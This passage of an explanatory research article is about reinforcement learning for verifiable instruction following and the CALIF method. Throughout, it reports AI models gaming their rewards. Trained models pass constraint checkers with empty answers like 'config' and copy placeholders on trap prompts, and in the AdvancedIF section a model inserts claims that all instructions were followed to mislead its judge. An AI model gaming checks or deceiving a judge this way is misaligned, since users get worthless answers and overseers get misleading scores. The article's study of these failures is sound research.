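The score rose by 11 points on the constraint types used in training and by 19 on IFBench's new ones. The largest gain in pass rate, from 7.0% to 48.1%, was on rules about individual words, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. However, some of the new types closely resemble training types. Both lists include writing palindromes and putting a given keyword in a given position in a given sentence. The IFBench gain therefore overstates how well the training carries over to entirely new kinds of constraint.

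Variety in the training data helped. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with up to three, although IFBench prompts have at most two. For constraints that include a number, training on a wider range than the test used worked about as well as training on the test's own range, or better. Training only on numbers outside the test range worked less well.

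The fall in the AlpacaEval score from 33.5% to 21.3% was an early sign that the answers had become less useful. One training prompt contained a problem about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. It also required the word "interview" at least five times, four other keywords, six highlighted sections and at least 972 words. The trained model repeatedly wrote the five keywords in bold and didn't solve the problem.

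Pyatkin and colleagues tried to fix this with a reward model trained on human preferences. An answer that passed at least one check gained 1 point if the reward model rated it above a threshold and lost 0.5 otherwise. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6%, but the IFBench score fell to 30%, so the model kept only about a quarter of its gain on new constraints.

### VerIF's code checks and model judge

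A short program can't check a constraint on style, so *VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses code to verify length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to judge everything else. Each of the two checks gives 1 if the answer meets all the constraints it covers and 0 if not, and the reward is their average. An answer with the right length and keywords but the wrong style earns 0.5.

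The VerInstruct data set has about 22,000 instructions, with an average of 6.2 constraints each. A language model wrote most of the constraints by listing conditions that an existing answer to each instruction already met. A script derived the length limits from the same answer. Each combination of constraints should therefore be compatible with at least one real answer, which random sampling can't ensure.

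The next table shows the effect on Tulu 3 after SFT alone. CFBench covers a wide range of constraints, including soft ones.

| Test | Before | After VerIF |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict | 68.4 | 84.5 |
| CFBench | 63.0 | 72.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 7.9 | 22.0 |
| GSM8K | 78.8 | 83.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 36.4 | 36.0 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that the training leaves general abilities intact. Their AlpacaEval result is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the starting model scored only 7.9%, so its score had little room to fall. IF-RLVR, by contrast, started from a model that had already learned to give better chat answers through preference training. The second model in the *VerIF* experiments, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, fell slightly on AlpacaEval, from 16.6% to 15.5%.

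The judge did seem to matter. With code checks alone, Tulu 3 reached 74.7% on IFEval but only 59.0% on CFBench, below its starting score. About 78% of the constraints in the data were soft, so this version gave no reward for meeting most of them. The judge occupied eight GPUs, however, and computing the rewards took about 80% of the time in each training step. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on QwQ's verdicts needed one GPU and brought IFEval to 80.0%.

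### Full credit for "No. 0 1 2 3 4"

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested whether high scores on IFBench reflect good answers. They measured constraint satisfaction with IFBench's own programs under loose scoring. To measure response quality, they had judge models rate from 1 to 10 how well each answer served the request, omitting the constraint from the judge's prompt.

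In the clearest example, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a full explanation when it received only the request, and three judges rated the explanation 9.33 on average. When a constraint required exactly five numbers, the model answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The checker gave this answer full credit, but the judges rated it 2.00. Among the frontier models tested, those that satisfied more constraints tended to give lower-quality responses. All of them answered the same requests well without the constraints.

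That comparison doesn't show what training did, because the models differ in many ways. The released Olmo 3 models provide better evidence. In all three matched pairs, the checkpoint after reinforcement learning satisfied more constraints than the one before it but gave worse answers. But *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that this training also rewarded mathematics and code, so the constraint reward may not be the only cause.

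A controlled experiment by Yoon and colleagues gives better evidence. They ran IF-RLVR on 95,373 prompts released with IFBench, each with one to five constraints. They used Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, each with and without thinking mode, and Tulu 3 8B after preference training. Across these five settings, average constraint satisfaction rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while average response quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0, with a drop in every setting.

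One prompt was to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. Before IF-RLVR training, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 met this constraint with an explanation that scored 7. After the training, its whole answer was "config", which also met the constraint but scored 1.

In *IFDecorator*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured the same problem without rating quality. They wrote trap prompts that invite a known shortcut. One asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, "like `<<title>>`", and the shortcut is to copy `<<title>>` itself. The traps were never part of the reward, so the model had no incentive to learn to avoid detection. With code checks as the only reward, the model took the shortcut on as many as 65.7% of the traps, and a KL penalty didn't prevent high rates. Adding a judge that checked whether each answer fulfilled the user's intent lowered the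 rate from 14.5% to 7.6% in the main comparison. A version without this judge scored 90.0% on IFEval despite its high rate of shortcuts.

Training on constraints can also make models worse at prompts that contain none. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, trained two models on IFBench's training constraints and then tested them on competition mathematics. The models increasingly opened with an answer instead of working step by step, and they solved fewer problems even with up to 32 attempts at each. When the researchers controlled how responses opened, the models' success rate changed. This suggests that training changed the models' approach more than it erased their skill, though the researchers trained each configuration only once.

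### What the reward leaves out

Bayes' rule shows which part of the task the checker misses. Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the constraints and $y$ an answer. Written in logarithms, the rule gives the probability of an answer under both as

$$\log p(y \mid x, c) = \log p(c \mid x, y) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(c \mid x).$$

The last term is the same for every answer, so the best answer is the one with the highest sum of the first two.

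The first term is high when the answer meets the constraints, and the checker stands in for it. The second is high when the answer is a likely response to the request alone, and the reward has no equivalent of it. If "config" and a full explanation both pass the checker, the first term is the same for both, and IF-RLVR rewards them equally even though the second term is much higher for the explanation.

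Yoon and colleagues estimate the second term with the average log-probability per token,

$$\ell(y; x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen reference copy of the model. For Qwen3 1.7B this average fell from −1.50 to −5.91 during IF-RLVR. In terms of the typical (geometric mean) probability of a token, that is a drop from about 0.22 to 0.003.

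The derivation explains why the reward doesn't stop a model from writing empty answers, but not why training moves towards them. One probable reason is that short answers pass more reliably. If each sentence has a 10% chance of breaking a rule, a ten-sentence answer passes 35% of the time and a one-sentence answer 90%. Qwen3 1.7B's answers did get shorter, from an average of 485 tokens to 152. The KL penalty should preserve the reference model's relative probabilities for answers with equal rewards, but its weight in these runs was only 0.001.

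### CALIF's two likelihood bounds

Yoon and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a bonus that grows with $\ell$, but the model learned to write long, repetitive text, because a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict. Response quality fell to 1.9, lower than with IF-RLVR.

Their method, Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following (CALIF), rewards a range of likelihoods instead. Before training, the reference model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without. The software computes $\ell$ for both answers as responses to the request alone. The answer written with the constraints gives the lower bound $\ell_0$, and the one written without them gives the upper bound $\ell_1$. If $r$ is the share of constraints that a new answer meets, its reward is

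$$r_{\mathrm{CALIF}} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0, \\ r + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[r > 0] & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1, \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1, \end{cases}$$

with $\alpha = 0.1$ in the main experiments. Suppose a prompt has two constraints and the bounds are −1.6 and −0.9. (The numbers are invented.)

| Answer | $\ell$ | Constraints met | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few digits and no explanation | −5.0 | 2 of 2 | 1.0 |
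| A proper explanation | −1.2 | 2 of 2 | 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.1 |
| One sentence repeated many times | −0.3 | 2 of 2 | 0 |

If the lower bound turns out higher than the upper one, no answer gets the bonus, and answers above $\ell_1$ still get zero.

GRPO scores each answer relative to its group, so even a small bonus can have a large effect. If all eight answers pass and four of them earn the bonus, those four get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, whatever the value of $\alpha$. If four fail, two pass with the bonus and two pass without it, a bonus of 0.1 gives advantages of −1.00, +1.09 and +0.90 respectively, so training favours the empty answers almost as much as the good ones. The bonus should therefore have the most effect on prompts where the model already passes often. This may be why response quality stayed near its original level for every $\alpha$ tested, from 0.001 to 1.

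CALIF does not need a judge. Training with a KL penalty already keeps the reference model in memory, so the method adds at most one extra pass through that model per answer.

### Results with and without the bounds

Across the five settings, CALIF raised average constraint satisfaction from 27.0% to 34.6%, while response quality barely changed, from 4.5 to 4.6. Experiments on Qwen3 1.7B without thinking mode show the effect of each part of the reward.

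| Reward | Constraint satisfaction, % | Response quality | Average $\ell$ | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.2 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| IF-RLVR | 41.4 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| Bonus that grows with $\ell$ | 36.8 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without lower bound | 43.0 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without upper bound | 30.7 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

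The model behaves as it does under IF-RLVR if the lower bound is removed, and its answers grow longer and worse if the upper bound is removed. A stronger KL penalty can't replace the bounds. When Yoon and colleagues raised the penalty's weight in IF-RLVR until response quality was back at 3.98, constraint satisfaction was 23.0%, less than a percentage point above the untrained model's.

They also tested the models on three benchmarks that score answers against written criteria, many of which no program could check. CALIF beat the starting model in 40 of 45 comparisons (nine scores in each of five settings), and IF-RLVR beat it in 14.

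These counts don't reflect the size of each difference. Three of CALIF's five losses were on "utility", the score for useful and factually correct answers, but each was at most a point. IF-RLVR lowered the utility score in all five settings, by as much as 10 points. Nine of IF-RLVR's 14 wins came from the two settings with thinking mode, where it did much less harm.

### Can model judges measure the loss?

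The quality figures come from language-model judges, and Yoon and colleagues report no human ratings. The training experiments used a single judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its instructions list depth and creativity as criteria, which could favour long answers and penalise a correct short one.

Model judges make many mistakes about instruction following. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) had people check 6,011 answers against their constraints, then asked models to rank the answers. The best judge's rankings correlated at 0.609 with the human labels, compared with 0.755 for human annotators. QwQ-32B, the judge in *VerIF*, reached 0.356. But the benchmark tests whether judges can detect broken constraints, which Yoon and colleagues used programs to do. These results therefore cast more doubt on *VerIF*'s reward than on the drop in response quality.

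Other evidence supports the quality ratings. The answers became much shorter and less likely given the request, and the trap prompts in *IFDecorator* caught shortcuts by matching text patterns. A reader can also see without a judge model that "config" doesn't explain a function. It is less certain how much quality fell, because a different judge or rating scale could give a different number.

A judge that supplies the reward is also open to reward hacking. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), a model in training learned to add claims such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge into passing its answers. The researchers solved the problem in their experiments by training a better judge on human labels and adding two criteria to each prompt, one against such claims and one against answers that break off. CALIF avoids this weakness, although a model could still exploit likelihood in ways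 the two bounds don't catch.

### Constraints that rule out a good answer

Some constraints make a good answer difficult or impossible. One in IFBench requires the model to output only the sentence stating the constraint and ignore all other requests. Another requires a slightly altered copy of the request and forbids answering it. A model that complies will get a low quality score, because the judge sees the original request without the constraint. The training constraints include similar copying tasks, so part of the measured loss in quality comes from following constraints correctly.

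That part is probably small. Only three of IFBench's 58 constraint types require copying instead of answering. If all types were equally common, these three would make up about 5% of prompts, and even a 9-point drop on each would lower the average by less than 0.5 points. The observed drop was about 1.5 points. Other constraints, such as using words with only one type of vowel, allow an answer but make a thorough one very hard, and their share of the drop is unknown.

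The best evidence against this objection comes from prompts on which the model met the constraints both before and after training. IF-RLVR lowered response quality by 1.26 points on these prompts. The constraints can't explain that loss, because the starting model had already written better answers while meeting them. On prompts where the model failed the constraints before training and met them afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points, and some of that drop may come from meeting the constraints. With CALIF, quality changed by +0.01 points on the first group of prompts and −0.28 on the second.

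How much quality a user would give up to meet a constraint depends on what the constraint is for. If a program will reject a ticket tag whose reason is longer than eight words, a vaguer reason within that limit is better than a precise one that is too long. A person who asks for an explanation with exactly five numbers would probably accept six.

### The constraint gain that CALIF gives up

CALIF raised constraint satisfaction by 7.7 points, less than half of IF-RLVR's 17.9-point gain. Part of IF-RLVR's advantage came from compliant but worthless answers like "config". Yoon and colleagues don't report how many answers were both compliant and good, so readers can't tell how much of that advantage was useful.

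Using a judge to reward quality leads to a similar trade-off. On Tulu 3 8B, a bonus from a 30-billion-parameter judge led to slightly better answers than CALIF (5.4 against 5.2) but lower constraint satisfaction (26.9% against 29.8%). The judge bonus had an advantage on quality because the judge used the same rating instructions as the final evaluation.

Improving the answers in a separate stage may sacrifice less constraint-following. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes reinforcement learning on constraints, mathematics, code and other tasks, followed by preference training with a model judge. At 70 billion parameters, the second stage raised AlpacaEval from 25.9% to 59.4% and average answer length from 253 to 495 tokens, while IFEval stayed within one point. At 8 billion parameters, IFEval rose from 85.8% to 89.6%. But the developers had trained these models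 on IFEval's constraint types, and the comparison doesn't include quality ratings for the constrained answers. These results are therefore promising, but they don't show that the second stage would repair a model that answers "config".

A joint score would make these methods easier to compare. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) uses one for MathIF, counting an answer only if the solution is right and every constraint is met. Without thinking mode, one training method had the highest mathematical accuracy, 31.4%, but another had the highest joint score, 21.4%. Open-ended requests have no single right answer to check, but constraints on content can make the checks cover more of what the user asked for. *LIFT* (2026) offers a benchmark and training data with such constraints, as well as rules that apply to only part of an answer, unlike IFBench's, which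 apply to the whole.

A company that trains its ticket tagger with a constraint reward can have people read a sample of the answers that pass. Answers to prompts that the model failed before training are the most useful to read, because IF-RLVR did the most damage there. If the tagger's reasons have shrunk to a word or two, the rising pass rate is misleading.
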